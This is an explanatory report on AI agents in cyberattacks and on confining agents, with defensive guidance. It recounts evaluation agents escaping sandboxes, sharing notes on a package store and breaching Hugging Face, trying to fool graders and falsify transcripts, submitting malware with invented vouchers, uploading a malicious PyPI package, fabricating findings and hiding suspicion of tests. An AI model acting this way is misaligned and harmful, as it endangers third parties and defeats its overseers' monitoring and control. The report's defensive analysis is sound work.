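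The ranges are easier than most real networks in ways that make local errors matter less. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. Their designers also included a route to the goal. The scores therefore measure how often a model can find its way through an unfamiliar, unmonitored network.

The missing defenders could matter a great deal. Suppose a model completes the range in seven of ten attempts, and each of the 32 steps would carry an independent 2 percent chance of discovery in a real network. The model would get through all the steps unnoticed 52 percent of the time, so about 37 percent of its attempts would succeed unnoticed. But one step may require many separate actions. If the whole attack took 300 actions, each with the same 2 percent risk, fewer than 1 percent of attempts would succeed unnoticed.

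*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested attacking agents with and without a defender. The agents succeeded at rates of 41 to 100 percent when the ranges were undefended. Claude Opus 4.6 then defended two of the ranges. The attacker took none of the 15 machines on a simulated military intelligence network, and on a simulated company network it needed three times as long and took 45 percent fewer machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that models could alter their tools to get past some defenses, but left warning signs when they met resistance. The models also missed hidden ways in and performed very differently from one run to the next.

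According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Models have since become much better at attacking networks, but there is less sign that they have become better at staying hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent, and 52 percent on evading detection, up from 51 percent. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

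It is also hard to know how much the models depend on flaws that test designers plant for them. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen found models did almost perfectly against a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero against a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software. However, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. AISI also ran several frontier models against a copy of its own working systems, and every model found something worth fixing. Defenders should not assume that a model will fail on their network just because the network wasn't built as a test.

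### Findings that models made up

Models have also given attackers false information. In November 2025, Anthropic described a state-linked espionage campaign from that September in which Claude carried out most of the technical work. The attackers had falsely told Claude that it was testing defenses. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining login details that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, so they lost some of the speed they had gained.

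Made-up findings can help defenders too. An attacker who tries an invented password causes a failed login on the local system, which somebody can notice. Models are especially likely to invent local details, because their training data rarely includes a particular company's file names and plausible names are easy to produce. ZionSiphon's imaginary folders are probably an example.

Newer models appear to make things up less often. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model fabricated completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. But these were ordinary programming tasks, and a model may behave differently in an unfamiliar network where it has less to check its answers against. Forescout's researchers still had to deal with false leads in their controller test.

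Neither the Frenos results nor AISI's range scores include a count of invented findings, so it is unclear how often current models mislead attackers. Not every such error matters to defenders, since an invented file name exposes the attacker only if someone is watching for failed searches.

### What to assume about each kind of local detail

Owners should assume that an attacker already knows any detail that matches a manual, a default setting or a standard design. AI has made this knowledge easy to get, even for rare products. Changing a default still helps, but only until the attacker can inspect the system.

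An intruder still has to explore a network to learn its layout and what each machine does, but now needs much less time to understand the findings. Evidence from Monterrey, Booz Allen's laboratory and AISI's ranges supports this. An uninformative name no longer protects a server from an intruder who doesn't know what it does. Staff who usually take a week to review unusual connections between machines may finish after the intruder has found everything of value.

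The names, addresses and settings of individual pieces of equipment are hard to guess from outside, as ZionSiphon's author seems to have discovered, but much easier to read once an attacker has access to the system. Help Net Security reports that attackers believed to be linked to Iran copied project files, which hold a controller's programming, from devices in the United States. An owner can estimate how long such details will stay unknown by checking how many copies exist and whether anyone who connects to the controllers can download them.

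A model will probably find it harder to learn how a particular plant behaves physically. It can explain how chlorination works, but a worn pump may not respond the way its manual says. Booz Allen's models moved equipment, but that is easier than causing a chosen kind of damage. An attacker who doesn't care what breaks needs little knowledge of the plant's physical behavior. An attacker's lack of this knowledge is therefore likely to protect owners better against precise sabotage than against a shutdown.

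The evidence is weakest for staff routines and normal activity, because none of these tests measured how well a model learns them. An intruder who has copied several years of email could ask a model how the company words its invoices and who approves them, while one who has just broken in would have to guess. The manager of the invented utility can reasonably expect unusual requests to expose a newcomer, but not an intruder who has already read the staff's email.

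Decoys and alarm thresholds will probably stay unknown the longest, because an intruder can't examine them without risking an alarm. A model might still flag a file as a decoy if it looks too valuable for where it is stored. The manager should therefore give a description of the office server's files to a model that has never seen the utility's list and ask it to pick out the decoy. If it succeeds, the manager needs a more convincing decoy.

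## Judging what an AI agent can learn about the place where it runs

Unlike an outside attacker, an AI agent starts inside the network with valid access. Suppose the invented utility's contractor sets up an agent to index the files on the office server. The agent will open the decoy file on its first day because its job is to open every file, so the manager will learn nothing from the alarm. The manager also can't compare a newly installed agent with its usual behavior, because it has none yet.

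The operator has advantages that the victim of an ordinary intrusion lacks. The operator built the environment, wrote the instructions and can record every command the agent runs, along with much of the reasoning it writes out. A human intruder can copy files and study them at home for weeks, but an agent, unless it escapes, does all its work on machines that somebody else controls and can switch off.

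Operators rarely run an agent only once, though. A developer testing a model may start thousands of runs, and if one in a thousand tries something it isn't allowed to do, 10,000 runs produce about ten attempts. Recording every run is easy, but someone still has to review the records. A run that finds a way to leave notes can also help the next run avoid its mistakes.

### What a sandboxed agent worked out

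In April 2026, AISI tested how much an agent could learn from inside a sandbox. Its staff installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on their research platform, blocked its access to outside networks except for connections to language models, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. The results appear in AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*

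The agent found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the settings, and the cloud provider from hardware identifiers and version numbers. A single request returned more than a thousand names of models that AISI had customized, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate chronology of the institute's research. These details, none of them a password or a key, were the sort that accumulate in any working system, and a model with enough general knowledge could put them together.

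AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round of questions, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. The staff had asked it to investigate, so the experiment tested whether it could find the information, not whether it would look unprompted. The experiment also covered only one agent on one platform. Still, an agent doing an ordinary task reads many of the same settings.

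Removing everything may not help either. AISI warns that an empty environment can itself suggest a test. A computer in normal use collects half-finished documents, old logs and colleagues' names, so a machine without them looks odd. An operator could fill the sandbox with invented documents and logs, but their names, dates and projects would have to be consistent, and a model can easily check that.

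An agent that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. It might even perform badly on purpose to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. The operator may not discover this by reading the agent's reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that, in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioral testing, the model suspected a test without writing the suspicion down.

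Applying the full-description test to a sandbox means asking what would still confine an agent that knew who was running it, on which machines and why. AISI's attempt to stay anonymous fails this test, but a barrier that blocks all outside traffic passes as long as it has no flaw the agent can find.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents that were trying to pass by cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model despite many attempts, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with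 one another.

The first signs came weeks before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines and ports to find which answer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal store of software packages as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

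An agent with a correct map of the network would have had little reason to sweep it. These agents did not know the local system, and their sweep exposed them two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's servers. Responders understood a good part of what they were seeing, but the early warning made no difference because nobody stopped the agents. A port sweep by a program assigned to hack may also have looked less alarming than the same sweep from a payroll clerk's computer.

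By the time of that alert, agents had already had administrator control of the package store for a day. They kept it until late on July 4, when their activity overloaded the store and it stopped working. Overload also exposed the Morris worm in 1988, and a missing local detail was not the main problem in either case. An alert on July 5 led responders to the compromise, nine days after it began. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential the agents had used. But the incident response leaders did not realize how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and early on July 8 agents were on the public internet again.

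Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses a language model to sort security records, and correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. The Decoder reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds. If each action had only a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the agents, 17,600 actions would have an 83 percent chance of exposing them.

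Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it contained. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It published its account on July 16 without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

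An alert about a different break-in solved the mystery. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions in its research systems, where agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of one of OpenAI's machines during its own investigation.

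That was 23 days after the port-sweep alert, and Hugging Face had by then reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' written reasoning, and it calculates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents were often frank in their reasoning, but the June alert also reached people in time and the breach still happened.

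### What one run left for the next

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but they report that about 1,200 agents found the message board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 percent joined in quickly.

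Agents new to the board did not need to repeat what earlier agents had explored. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would be useful to others. One agent acted as a recruiter, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to volunteer.

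A defense that punishes wrong guesses is less useful when agents can share what they learn. In Swire's example, a program has traps on eleven of the twelve ways to tamper with it. If 1,000 isolated agents each pick a way at random and get one try, about 83 of them find the one without a trap. If they go one after another and each leaves a note for the next, at most eleven fail and at least 989 succeed. Throwing out an agent that guesses wrong stops that agent, but later agents can still use its note.

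Wiping the board did not remove the knowledge either. The rebuilt package store contained none of the old messages, but some of the new agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. They soon found another way to leave notes in the store. OpenAI later found that training had in rare cases rewarded agents for improvising communication like this, and that the more serious forms had become much more common during one training run. On July 19, agents running on another model recovered material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

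Some notes were outside OpenAI's systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes on his weblog a later discovery that OpenAI agents working on a web research task had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. An operator can delete its own files but may not know that a disused wiki holds a copy.

The agents also passed on their mistakes. According to Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, the agents wrongly believed that the program scoring ExploitGym would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer in the wrong way. The belief spread through their message board, and hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's account puts more weight on stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues'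 explanation fits the messages better, since the agents had already found a general way to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. If this explanation is right, a false belief about their own test led the agents to break into Hugging Face.

### Nineteen actions at the AI Security Institute

Between July 25 and July 28, 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they did not have to break out of a closed environment. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in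 a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the fraction is weak evidence of how often another evaluation would produce such actions.

In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The agent appears to have chosen the project by mistake. According to a diagram from AISI's technical paper, which Willison reproduces, it searched the internet for keywords from its task and found a repository that it wrongly assumed was related to the task.

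Strangers noticed the suspicious code before AISI did. A member of the public ran it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it contained malware, and a maintainer of the project refused to approve it. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and had one of its invented people defend the code. The strangers knew what a normal contribution to their project looked like, and the agent did not know this well enough.

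On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Using Tor can attract a lot of attention on a network where nobody else uses it. As with the second phone at FireEye, this was a local error only if the agent had another way to achieve its goal.

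The quick response on July 28 came after three days in which nobody at AISI had noticed the problem. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It also found that some prompts had wrongly led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed. This only partly explains the agent's behavior, because it sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

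Agents also left help for other agents here. One posted public offers to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

### Live systems mistaken for part of a test

In several evaluations in 2026, AI agents caused damage because they didn't understand where they were running, so operators can't rely on an agent's ignorance to keep it harmless. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six of those runs. The earliest case dated from April.

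Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environments. The models' task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden text, and they treated the real computers they came across as part of the exercise. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also reached real organizations while Irregular was testing them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action."

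| Model | How it came to attack a real system | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Recognized this in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It took a public software registry for part of the simulation | Considered the possibility and rejected it |
| Anthropic's internal research model | It could not reach its fictional target and looked for others | Stopped |
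| OpenAI model | The fictional target shared its name with a real website | Not reported |
| Meta's Muse Spark | The test environment had internet access by mistake | Not reported |
| Google's Gemini | It reached three real companies in May | Stopped each time, according to Google |

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, after wrongly concluding that the internet it was using was fake. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay." It came to think the internet was fake because it did not recognize the genuine organizations vouching for the security of its connections, and because it took the 2026 date on the machines as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training data ends months before anyone uses the model,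 so it can mistake the current date for an invented one. When automatic scanners began installing the package, the model took them for part of the exercise.

Better information would probably have prevented some of this. Anthropic thinks its models would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. That list would have revealed nothing about the alarms. Hugging Face has since tried something similar from the victim's side, with a notice telling AI agents that a benchmark they may be looking for is public and that there is "no need to hack us."

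Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real, but that did not lead it to stop in any of its four runs. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but the three incidents are not a fair comparison because they were unplanned and differed in the task, the target and the evidence available to the model.

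The two victim organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had also not detected anything, although the models had used only basic techniques. Anthropic had the transcripts but had not noticed either. One person spending five minutes on each of the 141,006 transcripts would need almost six working years to read them. Once Anthropic looked for this particular problem, it found all three incidents in two days.

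### Whether an agent's ignorance keeps it from doing damage

These events bear on a potentially reassuring argument: an agent that does not know how its operator is watching or testing it should make a local error and be caught before it can do anything serious.

Developers have published arguments that resemble this one but rest on different grounds. Anthropic (2025) made three main claims in the headings of its report on Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it was weak at deception in such tasks, and it had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic also cited the model's limited ability to reason subtly about whether it was being evaluated. In February 2026, Anthropic listed limited opportunity for collusion as one of its supporting points.

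When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had largely stopped arguing that the model lacked the skill to do harm. It thought the model might manage every required task given enough computing time, no monitoring and "the ability to fail and iterate." Its argument now depended on the model being bad at acting covertly and at getting things right without practice.

Knowledge of the surroundings matters to that argument mainly because an agent with only one chance must already know the local details, which it could otherwise learn by failing repeatedly. Anthropic did not claim that Mythos Preview was ignorant of its surroundings, and an agent that had read every settings file on the network could still be bad at keeping a secret.

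The Hugging Face incident most weakens the assumption about practice. Agents failed for weeks, set off alarms and brought down a server, and OpenAI kept starting new ones that could use what the old ones had learned. The incident also weakens the point about collusion, at least for agents that can write to a shared service. These were OpenAI's models in OpenAI's test environment, so they do not refute Anthropic's judgment of its own model. But AISI's later agents also reused what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the trouble there came from an Anthropic model.

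Evidence that models are poor at hiding has held up better. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model carries out a secret task alongside its assigned one, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in about 3.8 percent of the transcripts with long written reasoning, while earlier models scored roughly zero. When the researchers told it to attempt only what it was confident of hiding, the most effective instructions led it to try a single task, at which it succeeded around 35 percent of the time. Recent Claude models also did not reliably keep a password secret through long conversations. The agents in July were not stealthy either, given the port sweep, the outage and the thousands of actions on Hugging Face's servers.

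A low success rate is reassuring only if the operator responds to the failed attempts. Suppose each time an agent attempts something harmful, it has a 3.8 percent chance of succeeding unnoticed, and monitoring catches the rest. An operator who shuts everything down at the first catch faces a 3.8 percent risk. An operator who lets 100 attempts go ahead, despite about 96 alerts, faces a risk of about 98 percent that at least one succeeds. OpenAI's staff were closer to the second operator.

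Operators also need to check their assumptions about monitoring. In its review of the 2025 report, METR (2025) thought that Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable its monitoring was, though it still considered significant sabotage by Opus 4 unlikely. The July agents researched ways to falsify their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts the outside investigators read. Axios adds that on July 19 agents were able to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. An operator can hardly assume that agents with this access don't know about the monitoring.

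The premise about recognizing tests has also weakened, though less obviously. Redwood Research points to Anthropic's claim that its assessment would probably have detected Mythos Preview if the model had been coherently misaligned, meaning that it consistently pursued its own goals. An agent that can tell a test from real use could defeat that assessment by behaving well in the test. AISI's sandbox experiment and the 29 percent figure both suggest that models are often able to suspect that they are being tested.

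But an agent that suspects a test can be wrong, as Mythos 5 confidently was. A misaligned agent waiting for a real opportunity would seriously risk acting in a test, where someone is looking, or dismissing a real opportunity as staged. Agents' inability to reliably tell the two apart still gives operators some protection, but only from an agent that cares about being caught. Anthropic saw no sign in its three incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass an exam.

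All these incidents happened during tests or training, usually with safeguards off, and behavior in ordinary products may be much better. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and tools of its commercial products. That figure measures how often an agent tries to attack, not what the agent would know if it did. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low," and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason.

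## Choosing protections that hold when the attacker knows the system

A protection passes the full-description test if it depends on something a description can't supply, such as a missing connection, a permission, a random key, another person's consent or the size of a pump. Few owners can replace every failed defense at once. It makes sense to remove unneeded connections first, because passwords and permissions on a machine matter less once outsiders can't reach it. Limits on accounts come next, followed by better secrets and then second approvals, which take staff time each time they're needed. Physical limits usually come last because they require new equipment, but where an attack could injure people, the owner should start on them immediately.

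### Remove connections that nobody needs

An attacker who knows everything about a controller still can't send it a command if nothing connects to it. In their August advisory, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend blocking the Siemens controllers' protocol at the edge of the network and putting a buffer network between the office and the plant. Their recommendations begin with an inventory, because owners can't remove connections they don't know about. The agencies warn that contractors may have remote access to controllers that the owners don't realize are exposed.

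Segmentation applies the same idea inside a network. If 30 office computers can each contact 10 plant machines, an intruder has 300 possible connections to try. Allowing only one office computer to contact one plant server reduces that to one. An intruder with a map of the network will see which computer to target, but must still break into both that computer and the server.

The advisory suggests one-way gateways, where appropriate, for plant readings that the office needs. A typical gateway has a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the office side, so the office cannot send anything back through it.

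Owners also have to trace indirect connections. OpenAI's agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach the package store, and the store could reach the internet. Owners can find such routes by listing what each machine may contact, then what those machines may contact, and so on until no new machines appear.

### Limit what each account can do

Least privilege means giving each person, program or device only the permissions its work requires. The computer checks those permissions at every request, and knowing the rules doesn't change what it allows. An intruder who has stolen a billing clerk's account can't use it to change a pump's settings, even after reading every manual in the building.

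Suppose each of the eleven employees at the invented water utility has a 2 percent chance per year of having a password stolen. The chance that a thief gets administrator rights within a year is about 20 percent if all eleven accounts have them, and 2 percent if only one does.

In a plant, the most important permission is permission to change things, such as the level in a tank, which many employees need to see but few need to alter. The advisory recommends turning on the controllers' write protection, limiting engineering software to authorized computers and letting those computers run only approved programs. Even with these limits, an attacker who controls an authorized account can do whatever that account is allowed to do, and can exploit any flaw in the software that checks permissions.

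### Use secrets the owner can replace

Many passwords are facts about the organization, such as its name and founding year. A model that combines such facts with a vendor's defaults, as Claude did in Monterrey, might produce 10,000 candidates. At ten guesses a second, it would try them all in 17 minutes. Guessing a random password of twelve letters and digits at the same speed would take about five trillion years on average, even if the attacker knew exactly how the owner had generated it.

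The advisory calls for passwords on all Siemens S7 controllers and multi-factor login for all remote access to OT networks. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a security key.

Secrets also have to be easy to replace, as Kerckhoffs required, including any key that produces other credentials. Agents regained administrator access at OpenAI on July 19 after recovering a signing key, which let them make new credentials that the package store accepted. Changing ordinary passwords would not have stopped them. For each secret, an owner should know who can change it and how long that takes. A password that a contractor needs three weeks to change is not much better than a secret network layout, which is also slow to change.

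### Ask a second person or device

Some actions are consequential enough to require approval from someone the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who knows that a manager must approve a change still has to get that approval. But the approval has to travel by a separate route from the request. If the operator and the manager use the same office computer, an intruder on that computer can make the request and approve it.

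A device can do the same job. Some industrial controllers accept a new program only while a switch on the front is in a certain position, and a remote attacker can't turn the switch. This protection disappears if the staff leave the switch in that position to save themselves a trip.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) warns of approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Checking 100 requests at five minutes each would take a manager more than eight hours. The utility should therefore require second approval only for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as reprogramming a controller, deleting backups or changing where a supplier gets paid.

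### Put limits in the equipment itself

An interlock is a device that blocks an action unless a condition is met. The advisory lists manipulation of safety interlocks and emergency shutdown systems among the possible results of an attack, and Siemens safety controllers are among the models that attackers are targeting. An intruder might therefore be able to change an interlock that runs as software on a networked controller, whereas a float switch that cuts power to a pump when a tank is full has no software to change.

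The invented utility already has one such limit, a dosing pump too small to raise chlorine above the safe level. It works only when enough water is flowing. Suppose the utility supplies 3 million liters a day and the safe level is at most 4 milligrams per liter. A pump that can add at most 12 kilograms of chlorine a day will stay within that level at the average flow. At night, when the flow might fall to a third of the average, the same pump at full speed would raise chlorine to 12 milligrams per liter. The engineer has to size the pump for the lowest flow, or add a second pump that gets power only when the flow is high.

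Physical limits are better at preventing too much of something than too little. For example, no pump size guarantees that the pump will run. An interlock that shuts off the supply when the water is unsafe also gives an attacker a way to cause a shutdown, though a shutdown is usually less harmful than supplying unsafe water.

### Replacing the utility's weak defenses

Seven of the utility's eleven defenses failed or weakened against an informed attacker. The replacements below have invented prices, which include staff time.

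| Weak defense | Replacement | First-year cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login on an unusual port | Login switched off except during scheduled work, with the security key still required | $500 | An infected contractor's laptop during a session |
| Unpublished rules in the office security product | Approved programs only, and no administrator rights on everyday accounts | $2,500 | Misuse of approved programs |
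| Decoy file of control-system passwords | Real passwords made random and kept off the office server | $500 | Theft from wherever the passwords are now |
| Standard invoice form | Second employee approves any new payee or changed bank details | $400 | A careless or dishonest approver |
| Alarm on unusual chlorine dosing | Separate chlorine sensor wired to close the outlet valve | $8,000 | Loss of supply, or a faulty sensor |
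| Proprietary controllers | Small firewall that accepts commands from one engineering computer | $3,000 | An intruder on that computer |
| Undocumented 1990s computer | One-way gateway that sends readings to the office | $15,000 | Infected files that staff carry to the station by hand |

The total is $29,900, or about $3.30 for each of the 9,000 people the utility serves. The pumping station accounts for $18,000 of it. Until that money is available, the manager can unplug the old computer from the office network and send somebody to read the instruments. At $40 for one hour a day, the readings cost $14,600 a year, almost as much as the gateway, but unplugging the computer removes the connection the same afternoon.

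The replacements for the decoy file and the security product's rules block intruders but don't raise the alarm that the old defenses raised when an intruder didn't know about them.

### Confining an AI agent

An AI agent needs the same kinds of limits, and the operator should assume that it has read every settings file it can open. Pirch and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker knows the agent's source code, default settings and tool names. They compare the language model to an untrusted user of a shared computer, and the program that runs it to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each user can do. A kernel doesn't rely on users' promises to stay out of one another's files. By the same reasoning, a written instruction telling an agent to stay out of a folder is weaker than a program that blocks access to it.

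Researchers tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents, delivering them through messages or add-ons. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot, although four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot. Sandboxing clearly helped against the five attacks meant to test it. OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default, resisted none of them, while Nanobot, with its sandbox turned on, resisted all five. But all four agents gave one user's secret to another and sent messages to strangers.

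Replacing the original model with the more cautious GPT-5.5 cut successful attacks on OpenClaw from 16 to five, but on IronClaw only from seven to six. Pirch and colleagues did little to adapt the attacks to the new model, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. In OpenClaw, the model's refusals stopped attacks that the surrounding program should have stopped. An operator who worries that the model itself may misbehave can't rely on those refusals.

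#### Separate credentials for each run

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package store. Giving each run its own credential, which expires when the run ends, would limit what agents can pass on. A credential that one run posted for others would soon stop working, and it would never work on another machine if the operator tied it to that run's machine. The operator could also cancel one run's access without stopping the rest, and could tell from the logs which run did what.

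According to OpenAI, the agents reached the internet on July 8 through a different flaw, so better credentials would not have stopped them. Agents with separate credentials can also still leave notes on a shared service, so each run needs its own storage, or a package store that it can read but not write to. OpenAI's published plan includes tighter access to shared services but no commitment to separate, short-lived credentials for every run.

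#### No outbound access by default

After discovering its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access from workloads in the affected research environment, and later removed the package store from it. Under OpenAI's plan, research systems may contact only approved destinations. Technical controls block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another machine, except for a service that supplies cached pages for specific tasks. Other workloads may fetch live pages only on a case-by-case basis.

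Closing the network can make some tasks impossible. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on a website it couldn't reach, so it attacked the package store to get internet access. Operators who cut off a network should also remove the tasks that depend on it, or give the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish.

#### Controls that fail independently

On July 9, one of the agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls, which were separate from the sandbox, blocked the attempt, but the agent then got around them through the package store.

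Suppose two barriers each fail in 1 percent of runs. If the failures are independent, both fail in about one run in 10,000. If both barriers also rely on a shared service that fails in 0.5 percent of runs and takes them both down, both fail in about 51 runs in 10,000. The one-in-10,000 figure also assumes that agents can't leave notes for later runs.

OpenAI's plan requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computer cluster. The plan is also meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test these protections regularly, because changes that seem unrelated to security can open a gap weeks after the original check.

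OpenAI's coding product Codex can require a second approval through its "auto-review" mode. Another model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A reviewing model doesn't get tired, but it may miss the same problems as the agent if the two had similar training. A person should give the final approval for actions that can't be undone.

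### Old equipment, small budgets and the limits of prevention

The advisory tells owners to install critical patches as soon as possible after testing them in a development environment. A utility with eleven employees probably has no such environment, and the manufacturer of an old controller may no longer issue patches. The owner can still put a firewall in front of the controller, cut its connection to the office or limit the equipment it operates. These measures don't repair the controller, so anyone who gets past the firewall will find the same flaws. The firewall also needs patches, but the owner can install those without stopping the pumps.

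Money and staff are a harder problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that attackers have been short of skilled labor, and that AI could remove this limit and lead to far more attacks. It also discusses Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, in many cases attackers gain while investment is low and defenders gain once it is high enough. At first, extra effort helps attackers find gaps that nobody has closed, but once defenders have closed nearly all of them, further attacks mostly fail. A bank may already have reached the point where more AI on both sides helps the defender, but a small utility probably hasn't.

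Small organizations can at least begin with measures that cost little. In June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised in a joint statement, published by the NSA, that success "will not come from having the most tools" but from getting the basics right. SecurityBrief UK lists limiting unnecessary system access among its practical measures. The August advisory also suggests that owners who rely on contractors send them the document and ask them to carry it out. This takes the owner one email, but the contractor may charge for the work.

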